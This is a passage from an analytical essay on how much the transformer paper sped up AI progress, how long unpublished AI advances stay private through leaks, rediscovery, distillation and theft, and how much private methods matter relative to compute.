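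Selection bias may also have made the 22,000 too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms use less data, the statistical model underestimates the value of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 0.04. By Whitfill's first-pass calculation, they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. A rate nine times lower would reduce 22,000 to about 3, which is hard to believe when Patel and Han found a factor of 12 from changes to data alone. Whitfill's argument is a good reason to distrust the 22,000, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

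Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's contribution at 7.2 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). (Gundlach and colleagues credit them with an estimate of 60, but that appears to be a figure of 61 that Ho and colleagues quoted from earlier research.) Ho and colleagues assume that a transformer lowers the removable loss by the same percentage at every scale, so their estimate rises only from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵. The two studies' estimates are therefore close for very small models, where Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9, but differ by a factor of about 50 at 2023 budgets.

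### Testing the larger figures

The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ operations, where the fitted curve gives a loss of about 4.8, so even the gain of 29, at a loss of 4.4, seems to depend on extending the LSTM's curve slightly beyond the data. The gain of 77 requires extending it to about 10²⁰ operations, and the gain of 352 to above 10²⁴. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose writer worked on the 22,000 estimate, describes the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude".

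Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters. When they changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their first version put that total at 6,930, and they halved it in their November 2026 revision. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats it as conclusively shown that progress favoured large scales. Experiments on models with fewer than 30 million weights are good evidence for that, but they are not conclusive.

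Translation offers a check at the scale of real systems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compares the compute behind actual models on English-to-French translation. A recurrent system from 2014 took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. The smaller transformer of 2017 reached the same quality a fifth of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of 61. But this includes everything researchers learned in those three years, such as adding attention to recurrent networks. Against Google's own recurrent system of 2016, which already used attention, the gain was 9:

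1.4 × 10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 9

The top number is the compute for the 2016 system. The bottom number is the compute the larger transformer had used when it matched that system, 68% of the way through its run. At the same budget for the old method, the curves from Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of about 75-fold. The tasks differ, which may explain part of the gap, but the older models differ too. Google's translation system had many layers and a large team behind it, while the LSTM in the experiments had one layer and no attention. For a company deciding in 2017 whether to switch, the 9-fold figure was probably more accurate. It also fits the claim in *Attention Is All You Need* that the transformer beat every earlier single model on this task with less than a quarter of the previous best system's training compute.

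Researchers soon improved recurrent networks as well. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) introduced a recurrent translation model that used some of the transformer's techniques, including multiple attention heads. In English-to-French translation, this model and the larger transformer each beat Google's 2016 system by about two BLEU points, and the recurrent model used less arithmetic per sentence than the transformer.

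Much larger comparisons followed. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares 292 transformers with 380 models of a newer recurrent type, xLSTM. The models had up to 7 billion weights and were trained with up to 8.5 × 10²² operations. The recurrent models had the lower loss at every compute budget. However, Beck and colleagues helped develop xLSTM, so they had an interest in the result, and their main comparison used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention requires a lot of computation. *ParaRNN* (2025) reports more mixed results for adapted versions of older recurrent networks, also with up to 7 billion weights. These networks often beat transformers on benchmark questions, but at 400 million weights one of them had a perplexity (a form of the loss, so lower is better) of 18.56, compared with 17.00 for the transformer.

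These later networks show that recurrent models need not scale badly. They do not show that anyone could have built them in 2017, since xLSTM depends on techniques that researchers developed later, including a way to train it in parallel. They mainly undermine the figure of 352, which compares transformers on 2023 budgets with an LSTM that nobody had improved since 2017.

Counting operations also leaves out the transformer's ability to process a whole text in parallel during training. An LSTM that needs nine times as many operations could therefore take much more than nine times as long to train.

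### From gains to years

A developer without the transformer could make up for it with more hardware. Suppose that compute budgets grow 4.1 times a year, close to the 4.2 that Gundlach and colleagues took from Epoch AI. The time needed to make up a gain of g is then

years = ln(g) / ln(4.1)

Three years of growth multiply a budget by about 69, so a gain of 77 is worth slightly more than three years.

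| Estimate of the transformer's gain | Gain | Years of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, against all other designs | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.7) |
| Translation, against Google's 2016 system | 9 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budgets | 77 | 3.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | 352 | 4.2 |

Even widely differing estimates of the gain translate into fairly similar amounts of time, because the budget multiplies each year. For 2017, one and a half to three years seems reasonable, and the translation results favour the lower end.

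These figures are an upper bound on how far lacking the transformer would have set a developer back. They assume that the developer would have kept training the old networks and waited for bigger budgets, but it could also have improved those networks or found another design. The bound holds only if budgets would have grown as quickly without the transformer, and investors might have spent less on models that improved more slowly.

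None of the figures measures the effect of publishing the paper. Google had the transformer whether or not it published, so publication could only affect how soon other developers got the design. If a competitor would have found the design within six months, that competitor got it at most six months sooner because of publication, even if the transformer was a three-year advance over earlier designs.

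## Would frontier AI have advanced as fast without the transformer paper?

Frontier AI would probably have advanced more slowly at first if Google had kept the transformer to itself in 2017. OpenAI and others would have needed time to find the design or hear about it, so the early language models would have come later. But several groups were already working on similar designs. Chips, data and other methods would also have kept improving, so developers could have made up much of the lost time.

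### From the paper to ChatGPT

OpenAI was well placed to use the transformer paper. In April 2017, two months before it appeared, OpenAI described a recurrent network that it had trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One number inside the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had trained it to do that. But training took a month. Sutskever later said in a podcast interview that OpenAI saw almost at once that the transformer fixed a basic weakness of recurrent networks, and switched to it right away.

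GPT-1 came out a year after the transformer paper. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then adjusted it for particular tasks such as answering questions. Its decoder-only design also came from Google, where Shazeer and others had tried it for generating Wikipedia articles in a January 2018 paper that OpenAI cited. So GPT-1 drew on at least two Google papers, and Google would have had to withhold both to keep the transformer secret.

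| System | Release | Months after the paper | Part of the transformer used | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 12 | Decoder | General training on books before training on specific tasks |
| BERT (Google) | October 2018 | 16 | Encoder | Training to fill in hidden words, using context on both sides |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 20 | Decoder, slightly rearranged | 1.5 billion weights, text from 8 million web pages |
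| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 35 | Decoder, with some attention layers thinned out to save work | More than 100 times as many weights; learns a task from examples in the prompt |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | November 2022 | 65 | Decoder, in a successor to GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback; a free chat page |

According to Fortune (2022), Google, Facebook and OpenAI had all built powerful language systems on transformers by February 2022. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the transformer paper, was by then selling access to such systems through the start-up Cohere.

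Some of the additions in the table did not depend on the transformer. In January and February 2018, two other groups showed that general training on plain text also helped LSTMs with later tasks. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind posted their main paper on learning from human feedback on 12 June 2017, the same day as the transformer paper, and tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Both lines of work would have continued without the transformer, and would have been ready to use with it when it appeared.

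But when OpenAI replaced GPT-1's transformer with an LSTM and kept the rest of the method, the average score across its test tasks fell by 5.6 points, and the LSTM did better on only one task. A GPT-1 built on an LSTM would still have been a respectable system for 2018, but on the evidence about scaling, it would have fallen further behind the transformer with each increase in size.

Publication soon affected Google too. Four months after OpenAI used Google's transformer to build GPT-1, Google's researchers compared it with their own model, BERT, whose smaller version they had made the same size as GPT-1 for that purpose.

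### Google's hesitation

In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) called the company's response to the paper a mistake. He said that Google had "underinvested", had not taken the transformer seriously enough, and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". OpenAI "ran with it", Brin said, partly with former Google people "like Ilya". However, Ilya Sutskever had left Google for OpenAI at the end of 2015, well before the transformer existed. He brought OpenAI expertise and a belief in large networks, but OpenAI got the architecture from the paper.

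Other accounts also describe this fear. Jeff Dean told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that many Google staff enjoyed chatting with an internal chatbot called Meena over lunch during the pandemic. Google judged such systems as it would a search engine, which should be right every time, and they made too many errors. Dean said the company had not appreciated how useful they would be for things nobody asks a search engine to do, such as drafting a note to a vet. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google until 2022, also blames internal sceptics and worries about disrupting search, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO says Google nearly launched "ChatGPT" before OpenAI*. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, told the Associated Press that it would be irresponsible for Google to let people mass-produce generated content without controls,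 in an interview carried by Fortune (2023).

Brin's charge that Google underinvested is harder to accept as it stands. In October 2019 Google published T5, a transformer with 11 billion weights, about seven times as many as GPT-2. Google was building and publishing some of the world's largest language models, but it was not the first to reach GPT-3's size, and it did not turn its models into a popular product.

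Google may have lacked a reason to scale the transformer. In 2015, Blaise Agüera y Arcas led a Google team working on next-word prediction for phone keyboards. In an interview for MIT's Poggio Lab, he agreed that essentially nobody working on the problem, himself included, had thought it would lead to general intelligence. OpenAI was testing that possibility by 2017. The transformer paper therefore gave the architecture to a group that had a stronger reason to scale it than its inventors did.

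In early 2025, Patel asked Shazeer and Dean whether the transformer's inventors regretted publishing it. Shazeer replied that AI is not "a fixed pie" and that it had been nice to see the transformer spread, but added that Google now publishes "a little less". Dean described several options between full publication and silence. Google's phone-camera team, for example, has often put a new technique into the product before publishing the paper, while Google might never publish work it considers critical.

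All three men have reasons to defend Google's record, but Brin still admitted an expensive mistake, which was Google's failure to use the transformer, not its decision to publish it. Shazeer also said that Google probably needed to see how big the opportunity was, which was often clear from what other companies were doing. If so, secrecy would have slowed Google as well as its rivals.

### How close other groups were

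*A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) points out that the transformer paper did not introduce attention. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio did so in 2014. In 2015 researchers at Facebook and New York University built "memory networks", which used attention to search a stored text several times instead of reading it in order. In 2016 four Google researchers, including Uszkoreit, used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In March 2017 a team from IBM and Montreal applied "self-attention", which relates the parts of a text to one another, on top of an LSTM.

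Facebook came closest to the transformer design. In May 2017, five weeks before the transformer paper, its researchers published a translation system built on convolutions, which combine each token with a few of its neighbours and carry information further when stacked in many layers. The system processed all positions in a training text in parallel, marked word order with position vectors, and used attention in every layer of its decoder. Replacing its convolutions with self-attention would have produced most of a transformer.

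The transformer paper's own results allow a comparison between the two designs.

| Translation task | Facebook's system: BLEU | Its training compute | Transformer: BLEU | Its training compute | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 27.3 (smaller model) | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 |
| English to French | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 41.8 (larger model) | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |

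The transformer performed better in both cases and used less compute, so the ratios understate its advantage. Still, they are far below the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate over a plain LSTM. A 2.9-fold gain equals nine months of compute growth, and a 6.5-fold gain equals sixteen. Uszkoreit said on iHeart's *What's Your Problem?* that the team got the best score with about a tenth of the training compute.

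Other researchers had most of the parts by June 2017, but nobody outside Google had put them together, even though memory networks had been public for two years. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of recurrent networks, claims to have published a first kind of transformer in 1991, which would be an even longer gap. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier contrasts this claim with the decades of work it took to make such ideas scale. Whether or not Schmidhuber is right, a published idea can go unused for a long time if the chips and data are missing.

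By 2017, suitable chips existed, and their design was leading researchers towards architectures like the transformer. Shazeer recalled in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that he joined the team after overhearing colleagues in a hallway propose replacing LSTMs with attention. In *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), Stellar Moments reports from a conference in Munich that Llion Jones, another author, called the transformer an engineering breakthrough rather than an architectural one. The team arranged existing components to suit Google's chips, making matrix multiplications as large as possible. Jones said that processing a thousand words at once means a thousandfold increase in speed. The number of sequential steps does fall by that factor, but the total work does not, and the measured savings in training compute were closer to tenfold.

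Facebook's engineers had similar chips and the same motive for dropping recurrence, but technical details could have delayed them. An attention-only network trains badly if its attention scores are not scaled, and a team that tried one and got poor results might well have gone back to convolutions. The paper may have helped outsiders most by showing that the simple version worked. Even so, several groups were close to the same design, so rediscovery within eighteen months looks more likely than not. Three years would be surprising but possible.

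### Could another architecture have done the job?

Without the paper, developers would not have needed to rediscover the transformer if another architecture scaled as well. Shazeer thinks recurrent networks, the older design, could have led to similar progress, with difficulty. At a panel NVIDIA hosted in 2024, he compared them to steam engines, which could have powered the whole industrial revolution but would have been "a pain" next to internal combustion. Jones said in Munich that most researchers would expect recurrent networks to work just as well as transformers if they scaled as effectively.

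Modern experiments give this some support. xLSTM was competitive with transformers, and state-space models offer another alternative. They compress everything read so far into a state of fixed size, but update it by a rule simple enough for chips to train on many positions in parallel. In 2024 Nvidia researchers trained several 8-billion-weight models on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space model did well on many tasks but fell behind the transformer on those that required copying or looking up earlier text. A hybrid with attention in only about 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all twelve standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

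Larger hybrids have since had mixed results. In October 2025 Moonshot reported that a 48-billion-weight model with one full attention layer for every three that use less compute outperformed a version with full attention throughout, with both trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The same month MiniMax, another Chinese company, returned to full attention for its M2 model, after finding that the hybrid it used in the previous generation had weaknesses in multi-step reasoning that became clear only at larger scale. Nvidia still uses hybrids, including Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active for each token. The company claims up to 7.5 times the throughput of similar open models, according to gentic.news.

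Attention has therefore been hard to remove completely. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof by Josh Alman and Hantao Yu that any alternative whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length must fail at certain tasks. The proof rests on a standard but unproven conjecture about computation. Gwern, who catalogued dozens of attempts to reduce the computation attention requires, concluded in mid-2023 that none had replaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. TheSequence's *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (2026) observes that almost any frontier model still contains a transformer.

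None of this settles what would have happened after 2017, because the transformer's success gave it further advantages over other architectures. In *Lessons from Llion Jones*, Buteau quotes Jones as saying that the team designed the transformer for the hardware of the time, whereas "now, of course, the hardware is designed for the transformer". Engineers have also spent years tuning software and training recipes for it. Jones adds that more people would be looking for something better if the current technology were worse. Without the paper, the researchers who spent 2018 and 2019 improving transformers would have been improving convolutional and recurrent networks.

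A quick substitute for the transformer seems unlikely, though. Competitive state-space language models arrived only at the end of 2023, and xLSTM in 2024. More effort would have produced them sooner, but probably not by 2018. And since the best hybrids still use some attention, researchers who pursued other designs would have had good reason to add self-attention. Rival architectures therefore limited how much a developer could lose by not having the transformer, but the developer would more likely have caught up by rediscovering it.

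### A model of the delay

Suppose that Google had published neither the paper nor its sequels. Let R be the number of months until another group finds the design, and L the number until it leaks. Outsiders then get it after

D = min(R, L)

months. If they had to repeat every later step at the original pace, each later milestone would slip by D. GPT-3 would have come out in November 2020 with a delay of 6 months, in November 2021 with 18, and in May 2023 with 36.

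That is too pessimistic, because a laboratory that starts late has better tools. With compute budgets growing 4.1 times a year, one that got the transformer 18 months late would have about eight times as much compute for its first experiments, so it could skip some small models. It would also have more web text, and techniques for general training and human feedback that others had developed on older networks in the meantime.

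To include this, suppose that work which originally took m months takes only (1 − r)m months after a late start. The milestone then comes D + (1 − r)m months after June 2017 instead of m, so

remaining delay = D − rm

or zero, if this is negative. No one has measured r. The table uses 0.2, which means that outsiders recover one month in every five. For GPT-3 after an 18-month delay, the result is 18 − 0.2 × 35 = 11 months.

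| Milestone | Months after the paper (m) | Remaining delay if D = 6 | If D = 18 | If D = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 34 |
| GPT-3 | 35 | 0 | 11 | 29 |
| ChatGPT | 65 | 0 | 5 | 23 |
| The frontier of December 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

If outsiders made up one month of delay every three months, ChatGPT would have been late only in the 36-month case, by 14 months, and no delay would be left by now. The recovery could also have been slower. Investors bought chips on today's scale partly because transformers worked so well, and ChatGPT set off a rush of spending. Without those successes, budgets would have grown more slowly, and outsiders might have made up almost none of the delay. A short delay would hardly have affected investment before 2020, but a delay of three years might have.

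The 36-month column is probably too high for another reason. Outsiders could fall three years behind only if the transformer were worth three years of compute growth over their best alternative. The 77-fold estimate is just above three years of compute growth, but it compares the transformer with a plain LSTM. The measured gain over Facebook's convolutional system was much smaller. That gain may have grown with scale, but outsiders would also have been improving the alternatives.

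The table gives the delay for outsiders. The frontier as a whole could have been delayed less, because Google would still have had the transformer. If Google had scaled it as boldly as OpenAI did, it would have built the most capable systems on the same schedule, and the public might not have known. Google's record makes this doubtful. It was hesitant even when OpenAI was competing with it, and it would have had less reason to hurry without GPT-1 as a rival or GPT-3 as evidence of what scaling could achieve.

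Some conclusions hold for all three delays. GPT-1 would have come later unless outsiders could make up more than half a month of the delay for every month of the original work, which is implausible so soon after the start. If they made up any time, the delay would have shrunk, so the paper made more difference to the models of 2018 than it does to those of 2026. Google would have had the transformer to itself for a while, and its own caution would have been the main limit on how fast the frontier moved. Large language models would still have been built with any delay in this range, but the delay would have changed when they arrived and who built them first.

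ChatGPT's release date is not robust in this way. With r at 0.2, publication brought it forward by between zero and almost two years, and most of that range comes from uncertainty about D. Besides being rediscovered, an unpublished idea can spread when people who know it leave. The paper listed Gomez, then an intern, under the University of Toronto, and another of its eight authors, Illia Polosukhin, left Google the year it was published to found a company.

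## How long do unpublished advances stay private?

Keeping an advance secret delays rivals only until the idea leaks or they find it themselves. Where good records exist, leading rivals have usually caught up within about a year of learning that an advance was possible, and sometimes within months. The method behind OpenAI's o1 model stayed private for longer before rivals knew what it could do than after.

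### How ideas leave a laboratory

The simplest way for an unpublished advance to leave a company is for a researcher who knows about it to change jobs. In 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The law forbids departing employees to take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that it used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. Neither Shazeer's move nor Jumper's shows that a particular secret went with them.

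Rivals also make the same discovery independently, as academics did with public-key cryptography after British intelligence had kept it secret. In AI, this happened with DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla result on how to divide compute between network size and training text. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the result before DeepMind published it, according to Buck and Anders of Redwood Research in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* DeepMind's paper therefore mainly informed people outside those three companies.

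A product can also reveal part of its design. A language model scores possible next tokens by multiplying an internal vector by a fixed matrix. If the vector has d entries, the lists of scores can vary in only d independent directions, even if each list covers 100,000 tokens. In March 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sent many prompts to OpenAI's models and counted those directions. They found the vector length of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had not disclosed, and recovered the whole final matrix of two smaller models for under $20. OpenAI then changed its service to block the attack. The attack revealed only the vector length and the final matrix, which is far less than someone would need to know to train such a model.

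Distillation gets much more out of a product. Strictly, the term means training a small model on a larger one's full set of probabilities for each token, but it now also covers training on a rival's written answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, from at least 10 million alleged exchanges of perhaps 10,000 tokens each. Far fewer can be enough, as DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass the abilities of its own R1 model on to smaller ones.

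| Model | Active weights | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make training several times more efficient, but probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Distillation also copies a model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them. If a new architecture halves the cost of training, a rival that distils the resulting model still has to do its own large training runs at the old cost. Distillation may get around secrecy about data more easily, because a model's answers carry over some of what it learned from its data. This matters because Patel and Han found that newer data had improved efficiency more than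 newer designs.

Thieves have also taken AI secrets. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their latest technology, and copied details of its design. The New York Times first reported the theft in July 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. Companies can hide thefts or fail to notice them, so there have probably been others.

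### Reproducing GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3's design and main settings in May 2020 but withheld the weights and the software that spread the training over thousands of chips. Other developers took between seven months and two years to build models of similar size.

| Developer and model | Number of weights | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Gopher | 280 billion | 7 to train, 19 to announce | Nobody outside |
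| Naver, HyperCLOVA | 204 billion | 12 | Nobody outside |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 15 | Nobody outside |
| Microsoft and Nvidia, Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 17 | Nobody outside |
| Meta, OPT | 175 billion | 24 | Researchers, on request |
| BigScience, BLOOM | 176 billion | 26 | Anyone |

Compute was the biggest obstacle, so groups without a large budget needed a sponsor. The cloud company CoreWeave gave free chips to EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, partly to test its own hardware. EleutherAI used them to train a model with 20 billion weights. French research agencies provided about €3 million worth of computing for BLOOM.

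The second obstacle was engineering skill. Splitting a network across many chips without leaving most of them idle is hard, and few people had done it. Nvidia made this easier by publishing Megatron-LM, a code library for training large transformers, in September 2019 and extending it in 2021. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used it. Sid Black of EleutherAI found it frustrating to work with but "really fast". A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 thought a high school student could do the same with this code and enough money.

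Finding the underlying ideas was a smaller obstacle only because OpenAI and Google had published them. If OpenAI had also withheld the architecture and settings, finding them might have been the larger obstacle. The effect of one laboratory's secrecy can also depend on what others publish. OpenAI never released its training software, but that mattered little once Nvidia published a library that could replace it.

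Much of the 24-month delay came before the work began. Meta took 78 days to develop OPT, including 33 days of training, and another four months to publish it, which adds up to less than seven months. GPT-3 had used far more compute than the trend predicted, perhaps as much as the trend would have reached a year later, and other companies first had to be convinced that spending so much was worthwhile. DeepMind was already scaling up language models when the GPT-3 paper appeared, but the researcher Geoffrey Irving said that GPT-3 added an "organizational push". Learning that scaling worked may have helped the richest laboratories more than any of the settings in the paper.

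Gopher also shows how misleading publication dates can be. DeepMind had the model, which is larger than GPT-3, by the end of 2020 but did not announce it until a year later. OpenAI also had GPT-3 for months before publishing.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without disclosing how it had trained the model. Earlier models usually began to answer at once, while o1 first wrote out a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI hid this reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage.

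Competitors still learned a good deal from the announcement. OpenAI said it had taught o1 to reason using large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Two graphs showed accuracy on a mathematics contest rising steadily, one with the compute used for this training and the other with the time o1 had to think. OpenAI also printed several complete chains of reasoning as examples. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked, but not which algorithm OpenAI had used, which problems it had trained o1 on or how it had scored the answers.

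DeepSeek showed a preview of a similar model ten weeks later. In January 2025, four months after o1, it released R1 with its weights and a paper on the method. R1's central algorithm has the model write a group of answers to the same problem. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward r, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

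If one answer out of four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer's advantage is about +1.7 and each wrong answer's is about −0.6. Training makes the right answer's tokens more likely and the wrong answers' tokens less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the problem has no effect on training.

DeepSeek started from the untuned version of its V3 model. This training alone raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried scoring individual steps of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible continuations, two techniques that some outsiders had suspected were behind o1. The paper reported that neither worked well at scale, so its readers could skip them.

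This was quick partly because DeepSeek had published the algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, and had a strong model to apply it to. DeepSeek also seems to have needed less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and, much more speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek answered that R1 had not copied reasoning written by those models, though its web data contained some AI-generated text.

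OpenAI had kept its work on reasoning private for much longer before the launch. Buck and Anders say the work existed by November 2023, at least ten months earlier, under the internal name Q*. They have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the technique.

It is less clear how fast other US laboratories caught up. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Anthropic's first reasoning product came out in February 2025, five months after o1. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suspects in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the full benefit took longer still. On an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time of o1, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both accounts could be true, since a team can get a method working in two weeks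 but need a year to build the training problems and infrastructure to exploit it fully. But others attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to AI coding agents, so the year's lag in exploiting the method is only a hypothesis.

DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 is evidence that outsiders can get an idea without matching the result. DeepMind described the model only in outline in late 2020. Within seven months, academics had used that outline to build RoseTTAFold, but it was less accurate. By Epoch AI's reading of a published graph, it scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The missing details still accounted for about ten percentage points when DeepMind published them.

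### How much do private methods matter?

If the leading companies depended on secret methods, they should get more performance from the same compute than others do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted this equation:

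ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and C is the training compute. δ is the advantage shared by all models released in the same period, ν is the advantage shared by all models from the same developer, and ε is the remainder specific to the individual model. Using the log-odds on the left side keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%.

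Dividing an effect by β turns it into an equivalent amount of compute. Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had a δ of 0.692 compared with the first (October 2022 to September 2023), and β was 0.789:

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

Shared algorithmic progress was therefore equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. All of that gain came between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. We would expect this pattern if companies had stopped sharing, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that they did. Among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain was only about 2.2-fold and statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

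Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance and the developer 14%. Differences between individual models accounted for almost half. Even within one company, the models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

Compute mattered much more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues calculate that it explained 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The table breaks down the improvement between those two models and the change between the smallest models from major developers that could score 15%.

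| Source of the change, in log-odds | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest models to score 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives progress at the frontier, while company-specific methods mostly help firms make small models with less compute. They found that Nvidia and Microsoft used compute most efficiently, each about 61 times as efficiently as small developers.

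"Secret sauce" is a misleading name for some of this, though. Minitron 4B's efficiency gain came from Nvidia already owning a larger model, and Nvidia published the method. It cut down a model with 15 billion weights and retrained what was left on 94 billion tokens, with the original as teacher. Mertens and colleagues assign Minitron 10^21.4 operations of compute, which matches the retraining alone. Training the original took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than five times the compute of the 2023 model that Minitron supposedly beat on efficiency.

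The frontier result is also less reliable than it looks. It implies that the best model's compute grew 5,000-fold in 19 months, while growth of 4.1 times a year would give about 9-fold. Llama 2 was not really the frontier in 2023, because GPT-4 was already out and considerably better. The compute for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, with DeepSeek-V3 as the final model, and again found that scale accounted for most of the improvement. But they put V3's compute at 10^25.8 operations, the figure one gets by counting all 671 billion of its weights. Counting only the 37 billion that are active for each token gives about 3.3 × 10^24, which is four times the compute of Llama 2 instead of 71 times. With that correction and their own value for β, compute accounts for about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 to V3. Correcting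 other models of this type would change β too, so a quarter is a rough figure, but 80 to 90% is probably too high.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments as well as final training runs.

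Some of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. The data of Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss, one of the measures laboratories have begun to publish, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

The samples differ even more. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they could not count the compute such models use while answering. On Anthropic's capability index, GPT-4o scores 127, GPT-4.5 scores 137, o1 scores 142.5 and its successor, o3, scores 149, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Yet the pretraining loss of o1 and o3 was almost the same as GPT-4o's, so most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 must have come from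 later training. The main analysis left that gain out. When Mertens and colleagues put the reasoning models back, scale mattered less at the frontier, although it remained the largest factor.

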